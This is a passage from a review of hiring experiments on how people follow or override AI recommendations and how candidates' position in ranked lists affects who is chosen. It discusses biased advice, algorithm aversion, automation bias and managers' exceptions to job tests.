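Some exclusions complicate the results slightly. Wilson and colleagues dropped 345 of 2,300 rounds because participants picked the unqualified candidate. The AI never recommended that candidate, so this also removed some rounds in which people went against its advice. They dropped another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended candidates in the first wave of the study. The effect is still very large in the remaining 1,526 rounds, and the neutral round indicates that recommendations alone did not push people towards either group.

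### Following advice they called poor

After the task, participants rated the quality of the recommendations and how important they had been to their decisions. These ratings are closer to a measure of distrust than the trust scores in the French study, because some participants rated the advice as poor without comparing it to a person's.

Even people who called the recommendations poor followed them in some rounds. These people were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs than when they had no AI. People who said the recommendations were not important shifted their choices by an average of 49.3 points when the AI went strongly against racial stereotypes, by favouring non-white candidates for high-status jobs or white candidates for low-status ones, but by only four points when it strongly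 matched those stereotypes.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that a bias is easier to recognise when it matches a familiar stereotype. A participant who sees software recommend only white men for management jobs may suspect discrimination and discount its advice, but may not be suspicious of software that favours Black candidates for those jobs.

The design allows other explanations. Each participant saw recommendations biased in only one of these two directions, so the four-point and 49-point shifts come from different people. Participants also rated the advice at the end, so those who had ignored it could truthfully call it unimportant. This would make people who called the advice unimportant look resistant to it, even if their opinion had no effect on their choices. It doesn't explain why people in the other group who also called the advice unimportant had followed it so closely.

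The analysis was also exploratory. The researchers started with many possible influences on people's choices and removed those that did not improve the model. They note that this method can identify factors worth studying but shouldn't be used to formally test them. A second statistical method picked out similar factors, but it used the same data, so it was not an independent replication. It is reasonable to conclude that a low opinion of software doesn't always stop people from following it, but the exact figures could change in a new sample.

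Participants also took an implicit association test, either before or after choosing candidates. The test compares how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a key with words such as "capable" with how quickly they do so when Black faces share that key. Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13%. When participants chose between white and Asian candidates, the change appeared in low-status jobs, where the preference for Asian candidates fell by a similar amount.

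The statistics support only part of this finding. The timing of the test changed the overall difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant effect of timing on how closely people followed the AI. The test may have made participants think about stereotypes without making them rely less on the software. Researchers have also tried more direct remedies, such as warnings.

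### Professionals who went their own way

The largest of these experiments with professionals found much weaker compliance. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Their 2024 paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the participants as averse to algorithms.

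Unlike the other studies, this one used real applicants whose performance the researchers knew. First, 528 members of the public added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. The human resources professionals then "hired" these people, and earned more if their hires had solved more sums. The bankers similarly chose whom to lend money to, based on how much each applicant had chosen to repay in a separate game.

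Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. They could see the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a short questionnaire that stood in for an interview. About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

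Participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the overall grades differed by two levels. Always following the software would have resulted in 100%, and choosing at random in 50%. Participants followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

Ignoring the software's advice cost the human resources professionals money. The fuller account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives the average number of sums solved by the people they hired and by the applicants the software preferred.

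| Software | Sums solved by those hired | Sums solved by those recommended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | n/a |
| Fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic model | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Participants received four points per sum, minus a wage of 100 points, and 100 points were worth €4.30. With the generic model, their actual choices were worth about €6.00, compared with about €6.85 if they had followed every recommendation. With the fair model, following every recommendation would have gained them only about 22 cents. They received no feedback on their hires' performance during the task, so they could not learn that the software chose better than they did.

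The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants and acknowledge that the models may perform worse on new ones. But participants did miss out on the extra earnings with the applicants in the experiment.

Underusing accurate advice in this way counts as algorithm aversion, but no group received human advice, so the experiment doesn't show that participants would have listened more to a person. The professionals may have preferred their own judgement to any advice.

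On average, participants rated the software's fairness and accuracy fairly positively. The human resources professionals rated it higher than the bankers did and reported relying on it more, yet their hires were hardly better than those of human resources colleagues who worked without it. Participants in this experiment relied on the software less than their stated trust suggested.

### How ignored software can still discriminate

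Participants mostly used their own judgement, but the biased grades still affected whom they chose. Those without software slightly favoured women over men with otherwise similar characteristics. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians.

Weak compliance and a change in who gets chosen are compatible. Suppose professionals make 100 choices between a man and a woman, and pick the woman 52 times without software. If biased grades change five of those choices to the man, women get 47 of the jobs. The other 95 choices stay the same, so the professionals look independent, but a slight advantage for women has become a slight disadvantage. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

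The evidence for this shift is stronger for nationality than for gender. When Gaudeul and colleagues analysed the grades for individual characteristics, the nationality grades clearly moved choices towards Germans, while the gender grades had only a marginal effect. The overall pattern also comes from separate estimates for each group of participants, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the differences between groups.

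EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short summary of the study, emphasises that people were as likely to follow discriminatory software as fair software. They followed neither closely, which this emphasis could obscure, but human oversight still failed to filter out the discrimination.

The researchers then held interviews and small workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. They were generally positive about AI at work. They were most willing to use it to analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge personal qualities. For instance, they doubted that software could rate an interview. They also thought they were better than software at judging individual cases, which may help explain why they overrode it so often.

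The participants who volunteered for interviews had two complaints that also apply to real hiring. They received no feedback on whether they or the software had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. These volunteers may have been more interested in AI than the other participants, and they gave their explanations after the experiment. The interviews suggest reasons for the low compliance but can't establish which one caused it.

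### Does advice work better when it suits people?

Selective adherence, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in public sector decisions, could explain why outcomes are biased even when average compliance is low. But the evidence for it in hiring is weak.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested the idea in Germany with 260 German speakers, most of whom had no experience in human resources. Participants reviewed eight applicants for each of two technology jobs. A slider beside each applicant showed a score from 0 to 100%, which participants could change. In one group, the software gave applicants with Turkish names and photos scores 10% lower than those of equally qualified Germans and never put them in the final selection.

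Participants changed the biased scores by an average of 11.8 points per applicant, compared with 9.5 points for the unbiased ones, and they were more often dissatisfied with the final selection when working with the biased scores. On average, they raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered those of the matched Germans. Compared with the changes people made to the unbiased scores, this narrowed the gap by roughly four points, but much of it remained.

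Only 54 of the 130 people who saw the biased scores, or about 41%, said afterwards that the software had favoured Germans. So did 15 of the 130 who saw unbiased scores. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. Some may have corrected individual scores that looked too low without realising that the software was marking down a whole group. A recruiter who corrects errors one at a time may never report the problem to anyone who could fix the software.

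Only one of several measures supported selective adherence. Participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the scores more for the management position, but the correlation was weak. Warmer feelings did not predict the changes for the software developer job, and neither negative feelings nor prejudice against Turkish managers predicted the changes. People with more negative feelings were somewhat less likely to notice the bias, but their feelings explained only about 5% of the variation in noticing it.

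The other experiments add little support. In the American study, neither participants' scores on the implicit association test nor their stated beliefs about race helped predict their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their professionals followed the generic model more often when it agreed with them. But in their own comparison, personal preferences influenced choices about as much with either model as without one.

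Gaudeul and colleagues made that comparison to test the economist Khan's idea that even an unbiased algorithm could increase discrimination. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6. An employer who dislikes hiring women will choose the man unless the woman is at least two points better. With accurate software, the employer knows she is only one point better and hires the man. Without it, the employer has to guess, and might hire her after mistakenly rating her 8 and the man 5.

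In this example, better information lets a biased employer discriminate more precisely, but only if the software is accurate and the employer believes it. The professionals in the experiment gave the software little weight, so the fact that it didn't amplify their preferences doesn't show that it would be harmless among recruiters who relied on it more.

### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments differed in more than their participants. The table compares the features most likely to have affected compliance.

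| Study | Participants | Choice | Form of advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux | 694 people in France who screen applications | One of two candidates, one more suitable | Matching rate or excerpts from an expert's calls | 55.4% chose the weaker candidate when software backed that candidate, against 35.8% without advice |
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 US online participants | Three of five candidates, four equally qualified | Ticks and crosses | Up to 90% gave most places to the group the AI favoured |
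| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 human resources and banking professionals | One of two real applicants, 12 times | Grades for each characteristic and overall | About 55% agreement with the strongest recommendations |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | 260 German speakers, mostly without hiring experience | Scores for eight applicants, twice | Editable scores | Partial correction of biased scores, and 41% noticed the bias |

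The studies measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement between their results, but not most of it. In the American study, the strongest recommendations raised the chance that white candidates got the majority of places for high-status jobs by about 41 points. In the French study, wrong advice from the software raised the share of wrong choices by about 20 points. The Joint Research Centre's professionals agreed with the strongest recommendations only about five points more often than an even split would produce. Only the first two studies had a comparison group that received no advice, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a better measure would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

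Professional experience can't explain the difference either. The French participants screened applications for a living and still followed wrong advice, while the human resources professionals in Italy and Germany mostly ignored good advice. The warning about discrimination also can't explain it, because participants who used fair software and received no such warning followed the software's advice just as little.

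The closeness of the candidates is a more promising explanation, since a recommendation can settle a near-tie even if participants give it little weight. The American study deliberately made its candidates equal, and those in the French study were close enough that more than a third of the control group chose the wrong one. In the Joint Research Centre's study, applicants could differ in six characteristics. Before choosing, participants also stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred, then saw a summary of their answers. This gave them their own standard to apply and may have made them less likely to defer to the software.

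The task may matter too. Nobody can reliably predict from age, income and nationality how fast someone adds up numbers, and the professionals' choices were no better than random. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people reject even the best available algorithm when outcomes are hard to predict. Participants in the other experiments had a job description to compare candidates with, so they may have found it plausible that the software could do the task well.

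The form of the advice differed too. A tick or a matching rate gives a recruiter an answer without the reasons behind it. The Joint Research Centre's software showed its grade for each characteristic, so a participant who thought income irrelevant to adding up numbers could see that the software had counted it and discount the overall grade. In the interviews, participants questioned which characteristics were used and how they were weighted. Time pressure may have added to the effect, since the American participants had about a minute per qualified résumé.

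All these features changed together from one study to the next, so their separate effects are unknown. An experiment could separate them by using the same professionals and changing only how close the candidates are or how the advice looks. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux recommend giving recruiters human and algorithmic advice at the same time, so that each recruiter has to weigh one against the other. None of their participants had to do this.

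In all of these experiments, participants reviewed at most eight applicants at once and saw information about every one. A recruiter with 170 applications can leave most of them unopened. The experiments therefore measure how far a recommendation changes people's minds about candidates they have been given to consider, but not how often software determines which candidates get considered.

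## Experiments on position in a ranked list

A candidate's place in a list can affect their chances even if nobody recommends them. Researchers have studied position effects closely in web search, where they can rearrange the results without users noticing. Hiring researchers have adopted this method and the models of attention developed with it.

### Swapped search results

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked on the first much more. They often did so without comparing the two, having looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first.

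This could simply mean that Google usually put the best result first. To test this, the researchers recruited more students and altered Google's results before they appeared on the screen. One group saw the original order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all the results on the page in reverse order. No student suspected anything. Judges separately assessed which results looked most promising. The table counts the searches in which students clicked on only one of the top two results.

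| Order shown | More promising result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First | 19 | 1 |
| Original | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

When the second result was the better one, students still clicked on the first more often, by 15 to 9 across the two groups, though only 16 students gave usable data in this part of the study. The quality of the results also affected clicks. When the page was in reverse order, the average click was at rank 4.03, compared with 2.66 in the original order, so students partly made up for the bad ranking.

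Joachims and colleagues called the preference for the first result a "trust bias" and attributed it to trust in Google. But all the students knew they were using Google, so the experiment can't separate trust in the search engine from a habit of starting at the top and stopping at the first result that looks good enough. Research on hiring lists has the same problem.

### How attention falls with rank

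The simplest model of position bias assumes that someone who has looked at one item goes on to the next with a fixed probability p. Everyone sees the first item, so the chance of reaching the item at rank k is:

attention at rank k = p^(k − 1)

Suppose a recruiter has a list of ten payroll applicants and p is 0.8, chosen only for illustration. The recruiter's attention is 1 for the first applicant, 0.8 for the second, 0.64 for the third and 0.13 for the tenth. The ten figures add up to 4.46, the average number of applicants the recruiter will look at. The top five account for 3.36 of that, or about 75%. In a list of 20, the top half would get about 90% of the attention.

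In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and co-authors (2008) tested several models by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording the clicks. A model in which attention simply decays down the list fitted the data poorly. Clicks on the early ranks were best explained by a "cascade" model, in which people read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result.

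If every applicant has a 20% chance of satisfying the recruiter, the cascade model gives the same attention figures as the decay model with p = 0.8. The two models give different figures when some applicants are more likely to satisfy her than others. In the cascade model, if the first applicant has a 90% chance of satisfying the recruiter, she has only a 10% chance of looking at the second, however good that person is. An applicant's chance of being looked at therefore depends on who is ranked above them as well as on their rank. But both models describe people looking for a web page, and recruiters often need several candidates and may go back up the list to compare them.

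### Shortlisting from ten or twenty

Fabris and colleagues, in a paper published online in December 2025, studied how list position affects which job candidates people choose. They recruited 142 people in Europe through Prolific, without requiring recruitment experience, and had each fill shortlists for ten jobs. Depending on their group, participants saw lists of 10 or 20 candidates, chose one or three, and saw either full profiles or summaries that they had to click to expand. Some participants read that an AI had selected the top candidates from 100 applicants, while the others read nothing about where the list came from.

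The researchers wrote 200 candidate profiles and paid other online workers to rate how well each one met the job description, with names, employers and universities hidden. They put the candidates in three orders. One ran from the highest rating to the lowest. For the other two, they sorted European and non-European candidates separately by rating and merged the lists, drawing the next candidate from the European list 80% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. Each participant worked with all three orders across the ten jobs.

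If candidates were interchangeable and position made no difference, half of all picks would come from the bottom half of the list. The actual share was well below that in every condition.

| Factor | Picks from the bottom half | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' fitness varied widely / varied little | 18% / 31% | <0.0001 |
| Summaries / full profiles | 22% / 27% | 0.0007 |
| 20 candidates / 10 candidates | 23% / 26% | 0.06 |
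| Choose one / choose three | 23% / 26% | 0.07 |
| "Selected by an AI" / no information | 24% / 25% | 0.4 |

The five-point gain from full profiles surprised the researchers, because full profiles make the page longer and the lower candidates harder to reach. Having to click on each candidate seems to discourage people more than scrolling does. This matters because some real products show a table of scores and open a résumé only on request.

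List length had a smaller effect than the decay model suggests. Under the model with p = 0.8, the bottom half's share of attention falls from 25% in a list of ten to 10% in a list of 20. Its actual share of picks fell only from 26% to 23%, so a fixed loss of attention per candidate doesn't describe these choices well.

### Separating position from merit

The figures overstate position bias, because better candidates were also ranked higher. For jobs such as paediatric nurse and marketing manager, where fitness varied widely, the researchers designed eight of the 20 candidates to be strong, four middling and eight weak. When the list was ordered purely by rating, a participant who read every profile and picked the best would take nobody from the bottom half. An 18% share could therefore reflect good judgement, and its distance from 50% does not measure bias. Fabris and colleagues interpret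 the gap between 18% and 31% as stronger position bias when fitness varies widely, but participants may just have recognised the better candidates.

Jobs such as driver and warehouse specialist offer a fairer test, because the researchers designed all 20 candidates to be equally suitable. For these jobs, the bottom half of the list got 31% of picks, 19 points short of an even split. Some of that gap may reflect merit, because the raters scored some of these candidates slightly above others and participants could have noticed the same small differences.

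Swapping candidates would separate the two influences. Suppose participants prefer Ana to Ben for the payroll job 70% of the time when Ana comes first. If another group sees Ben first and prefers Ana 50% of the time, and position helps both candidates equally, the arithmetic is simple:

Ana's share without any position effect = (70 + 50) / 2 = 60%

advantage of coming first = (70 − 50) / 2 = 10 points

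Someone who saw only the first result would have attributed all 70% to Ana's merit. In a longer list, randomizing the order also separates the effect of position from that of merit, since strong candidates then appear near the top no more often than weak ones.

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,079 online workers in the United States played employers on TaskRabbit, a platform for hiring people to do odd jobs. For each of three jobs, they chose four out of ten candidates in order of preference. One of the rankings used in the experiment put the candidates in random order. The candidates' records came from real TaskRabbit profiles, and all ten fitted on one page without scrolling.

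Each of the three lists had seven men and three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, which put eight of the nine women in the bottom half. Others saw a random order or a "fair" order that moved the women to second, fourth and sixth place. Further groups saw the same lists with the sexes reversed. The table gives women's share of the choices.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: fair |
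|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The order affected who was chosen first much more than who was among the four chosen. Someone choosing four people out of ten has to go at least as far as fourth place on the list. In a regression that controlled for workers' reviews, reliability and completed tasks, being ranked about three places lower halved a worker's odds of being the first choice but reduced their odds of being among the four by only about a fifth.

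In one list, men and women had similar records but TaskRabbit had put the women in the last three places. Women received about 5% of first choices in that order and 14% in the fair order, averaged over the three jobs. The decay model with p = 0.8 predicts a similar proportional rise, from 11% of attention to 37%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since nobody estimated 0.8 from these participants, but it indicates how much a few places can matter between similar candidates.

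Some participants deliberately chose from the bottom of the list, and one reason they gave was to "give inexperienced candidates a chance". In a sample of the longer comments, about 12% of the writers said they had tried to choose equal numbers of men and women.

### Equal exposure and unequal shortlists

Fair ranking methods usually assume that groups with equal exposure have equal chances of selection. Fabris and colleagues measured exposure with the decay model, adding up the attention given to each group's ranks. By this measure, exposure is slightly unequal even when two groups alternate down the list. With ten candidates and p = 0.8, the group in first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth place gets 56% of the attention.

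The candidate pools contained equal numbers of European and non-European candidates. Ranking purely by rating gave the two groups roughly equal exposure. Each of the two merged orders gave one group more exposure than the other, and the gap was about the same size in both.

| Order | Group with more exposure | European share of the shortlist | Non-Europeans' chance of selection compared with Europeans' |
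|---|---|---|---|
| By rating | Neither | 54% | 12% lower |
| Mostly Europeans first | Europeans | 59% | 22% lower |
| Mostly non-Europeans first | Non-Europeans | 50% | 1% lower |

Non-Europeans needed a large advantage in exposure just to reach equality, whereas the last two rows would mirror each other if exposure alone determined selection. Comparing these rows also gives better evidence of position bias than the bottom-half figures do, because the researchers moved the same candidates up and down the list.

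Equal exposure can still lead to unequal shortlists, because recruiters choose among the candidates they view. If a recruiter reads ten European and ten non-European profiles and shortlists three Europeans and two non-Europeans, the groups have equal exposure but selection rates of 30% and 20%.

Only some of the non-European candidates were at a disadvantage. Those with foreign names but European work experience and education had an 18% chance of selection, about the same as Europeans at 17%. Those who had also worked and studied abroad had a 12% chance. Origin may not explain all of this difference, because the researchers described the same skills and jobs in less common words for these candidates, as recent immigrants might. Raters who couldn't see names or employers also scored these candidates slightly lower, at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for the other non-European candidates.

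Order mattered most in the experimental conditions where participants chose mainly from the top of the list. In those conditions, non-Europeans had a 41% lower chance of selection when mostly Europeans were listed first, and a 2% lower chance when mostly non-Europeans were. In the other conditions, order made almost no difference. Part of this pattern is circular, because people who choose from the top will favor whoever is listed there. But that doesn't explain why only Europeans had a higher chance of selection when their group was mostly listed first.

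Fabris and colleagues suggest that recruiters give less attention to candidates they expect to be weaker, so an unfamiliar university and a low rank each reduce the attention a candidate gets. Their experiment did not track eye movements, so it can't show whether participants skipped these candidates or read their profiles and rejected them. The exposure figures come from a model that fitted web clicks poorly. If real attention didn't follow the model's pattern, groups with equal calculated exposure may not have received equal attention.

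### What recruiters said while choosing

The researchers also held video sessions with 12 recruiters, whose experience ranged from a few recruitment processes to more than 1,000. The recruiters thought aloud as they chose one of ten candidates for jobs such as project manager. They had taken part in a training programme on algorithmic hiring, so they may have thought more about bias than most of their colleagues.

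Most participants worked down the list from the top, and two moved in both directions. Some used the first strong candidate as a reference and replaced that person only if they found someone better. This search is more thorough than the one in the cascade model, which ends at the first good candidate, but candidates near the top still get the first chance to set the standard.

Four recruiters said that neither the order nor the candidates' demographics would affect their choice. "I'll have to look at all the profiles," one said. At the end of the session, the researchers showed the recruiters the two merged orders and asked how such lists might affect recruitment. Five said that rank would have a strong influence because recruiters have little time. One said that under pressure "the first person you see that fits the requirements" would be okay. All of them may have been sincere, since the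 four were describing themselves and the five were describing recruiters in general.

Most of the recruiters assumed that the list was sorted by years of experience or by the number of matching skills, but it was sorted by an overall rating. A recruiter who makes this mistake and wants someone experienced may stop before she reaches the most experienced candidate.

### Position bias or automation bias

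Telling participants that an AI had selected the list made no detectable difference to which positions they chose from. If participants had favored the top out of deference to the AI, those told about it should have chosen closer to the top than those who weren't. Position bias is therefore enough to explain their preference for the top, and the experiment gives no reason to attribute it to automation bias.

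It doesn't rule out automation bias, though. Three-point differences for list length and shortlist length narrowly missed statistical significance, so an effect of that size from the AI label could easily have gone undetected. The label also described the candidates as selected by an AI, without making clear that the AI had put them in order. The comparison group wasn't told that the order was random. The 12 recruiters received no explanation either, and most assumed that the list had been sorted somehow. If both groups of online participants thought that software had ranked the candidates, both may have deferred to it equally.

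A stronger test would keep the order fixed but tell some people that it came from software, others that it came from a colleague and others that it was random. Sühr and colleagues told all their participants, including those who saw a random order, that an algorithm had ranked the workers by criteria such as the likelihood of completing the task successfully. Their results show that position matters when people think an algorithm chose the order, but not whether it would matter less if they thought otherwise. The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted the computer's assessment, but did not report the answers or compare them with participants' choices.

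People can defer to software even when position has no effect, as they did in the French experiment, which varied the order of the résumés. How much this deference contributes to the influence of a ranked list is unknown.

In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) recorded which profiles people opened when working with an AI ranking. Their 93 participants, about 90% of them students, used a mock-up of an AI dashboard to choose and rank the best five of ten applicants. They did this for two jobs, head of marketing and branch manager at a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each. The first screen listed the applicants with their scores. The researchers had deliberately placed two applicants too high and one too low for each job, and participants had to open profiles to find the errors.

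More participants focused on the top-ranked applicant than on anyone else. This applicant was the most viewed for 36 people in the first task and 20 in the second, while an even spread would have been about nine people per applicant. Malin and colleagues call this status quo bias, meaning that people treat the AI's ranking as a default and stick with it. However, no group saw the applicants unranked or in random order, so position bias could have produced the same pattern. Viewing the top applicant most also doesn't show agreement with the ranking, since a participant who returned to that profile several times may have been checking for a mistake.

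Better evidence of automation bias comes from the 31 of 186 tasks in which participants opened no profiles and worked only from the first screen. All 31 selections contained errors. This behaviour fits the definition of automation bias, but the participants were mostly students with no real vacancy to fill, so they may have been uninterested in the task rather than confident in the AI.

Among the other participants, those who spread their attention more evenly over the applicants made better selections. The researchers' model explained only about 11% of the variation in selection quality, and more diligent people may both spread their attention more evenly and choose better. Some participants had read a warning that the system might make errors, and others had read that they were responsible for their decisions and would have to justify them. Neither message changed the relationship between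 even attention and good selections, but participants who had read the warning opened more detailed information than the control group and made slightly better selections. This analysis left out the 31 tasks in which participants opened nothing, so it doesn't show whether a warning would persuade people to open detailed information if they otherwise wouldn't open any.

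## Recruiters at work: field experiments and platform records

Students who pick an imaginary branch manager have little reason to check software carefully. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua instead hired 181 professional recruiters to screen applicants for a software engineering job, and offered them a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. He found them through an online freelance platform, where the advertisement presented the work as an ordinary assignment for a consultancy. All the recruiters had at least a year's experience, and 89% lived in the United States. They charged about $40 an hour on average.

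Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications one at a time and decided whether to invite each applicant to an interview, with no limit on the number of invitations. Because the applications were not shown in a list, position bias could not affect the decisions. The screen showed the applicant's name and buttons that opened parts of the application, such as education, so Dell'Acqua could count clicks and time each decision.

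Dell'Acqua told recruiters to judge only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that measured participants' mathematical ability, so each decision could be checked against those measurements as right or wrong.

The recruiters were randomly assigned to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, depending on the group. Recruiters with AI read in the instructions how accurate their software was, and those with the two imperfect versions also read that its mistakes had been on close calls. Everyone first practised on 12 applications and learned after each decision whether it was correct. They then assessed 32 more without feedback, and their bonus depended on these.

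The table adds the estimated effect of each version to the average for recruiters without AI. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
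| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Decisions that followed the software | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% software were less accurate than those with the 75% software. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The conclusion is based on the ten-point scale, where the gap is about 0.2 points and borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

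That ten-point scale combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. For an applicant who deserved an interview, a recruiter scored 10 for an extremely confident invitation, 6 for an invitation made with no confidence, 5 for a rejection made with no confidence and 1 for an extremely confident rejection. Two groups could make the same number of mistakes and get different scores. Although Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance, the safer reading is that the extra accuracy did not help recruiters, rather than that it made them worse.

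The difference in time is clearer, with recruiters using the 75% software spending about 11 seconds longer on each application than those using the 85% software. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people putting in less effort when they expect the software to be right. However, recruiters with the 85% software spent about as long as those with no software. The weaker software therefore seems to have made people more careful than usual, with little sign that the better software made them less so. The number of clicks hardly differed, so recruiters mostly spent the extra time on the same information.

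Experience may also matter. Recruiters who reported considerable experience gained 3.1 percentage points in accuracy from the 75% software and 1.0 from the 85% software, while the others gained 0.4 and 2.5 respectively. These estimates are too imprecise to be much help in deciding who should get which software. The paper is an undated Harvard Business School working paper, and the experiment also forms part of Dell'Acqua's 2022 doctoral dissertation.

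### Two ways to lose accuracy

Recruiters whose software was right about 85% of the time were themselves right about 74% of the time. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have made roughly 11 more correct decisions in every 100.

The agreement figures give a rough idea of where the mistakes came from. In 100 applications, the software was right about 85 and wrong about 15. The recruiters followed it on 74 and were themselves right on 74, which gives two equations:

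right advice followed + wrong advice followed = 74

right advice followed + (15 − wrong advice followed) = 74

Recruiters followed an estimated 67 of the 85 right recommendations and seven of the 15 wrong ones, so they made about 18 mistakes by rejecting good advice and about seven by following bad advice. Not all of these mistakes were due to the software, since recruiters working alone were wrong 28 times in 100. But an employer who worried only about recruiters following bad advice would miss the more common mistake of rejecting good advice.

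For the 75% software, the same calculation implies that recruiters followed only one of its 25 wrong recommendations but rejected 23 of its 75 right ones. People who were right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught nearly every error, particularly when the errors concerned close calls. The 53% figure may therefore measure something other than simple agreement, so the split between seven and 18 mistakes is only approximate. The comparison between the recruiters' accuracy and the software's doesn't depend on that split.

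In the simplest example, people using perfect software still went against it about 15% of the time, and they were wrong each time. They had read that it had been right in more than 99% of cases and had confirmed this in eight practice rounds. They gave up money by overriding it, as did the human resources professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, but those professionals did not know how good the software was.

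### Managers who overrode a job test

Outside an experiment, a single override doesn't show whether the manager or the software was right. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) answers this question for groups of decisions, using personnel records from 15 companies. The companies hired for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. All the companies gave new employees paid training, but half of them left within about 99 days.

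The companies introduced an online test of technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and fit for the job. An algorithm trained on earlier workers' performance rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and 48% received a green. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Locations adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired before and after its adoption. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed an average of 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

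To study overrides, the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. They then divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible in that group of applicants:

exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

Suppose a manager has five green applicants and five yellow ones for two jobs, and hires one of each. The yellow hire was chosen over four unhired greens, which counts as four exceptions. Hiring two yellows over all five greens would have produced the maximum of ten, so the exception rate is 40%. Each unhired green can add to the count, so dividing by the maximum keeps a manager with many green applicants from seeming more willing to overrule the ratings than one with few. Across about 3,700 groups of applicants, the average rate was 22%.

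A high exception rate could be a sign of a good manager or a bad one. Hoffman and colleagues set this out in a model where a manager's satisfaction with a hire is:

U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the applicant's value to the company, b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a misleading impression from the interview, and k is the weight the manager gives b. A manager with k = 0 overrides the test only after learning something about an applicant that the test missed, so more exceptions should mean better hires. As k rises, the manager makes more exceptions and the hires get worse. Frequent exceptions could therefore reflect either good information or bad judgement, and researchers can tell which from what happens to the people hired.

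Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, the people hired stayed 6% to 7% less long. The researchers compared managers at the same location and, with full controls, also accounted for the number and ratings of the applicants. They estimate that a company staffed by managers who made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers who made many (the 90th).

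Managers who made many exceptions may simply have had weak green applicants. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but hired later. If the manager had been right to prefer a yellow applicant, the yellow should have stayed longer than the passed-over green. Instead, the passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer, though this estimate is too noisy to rule out no difference. The evidence is stronger for cases where managers chose a red. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

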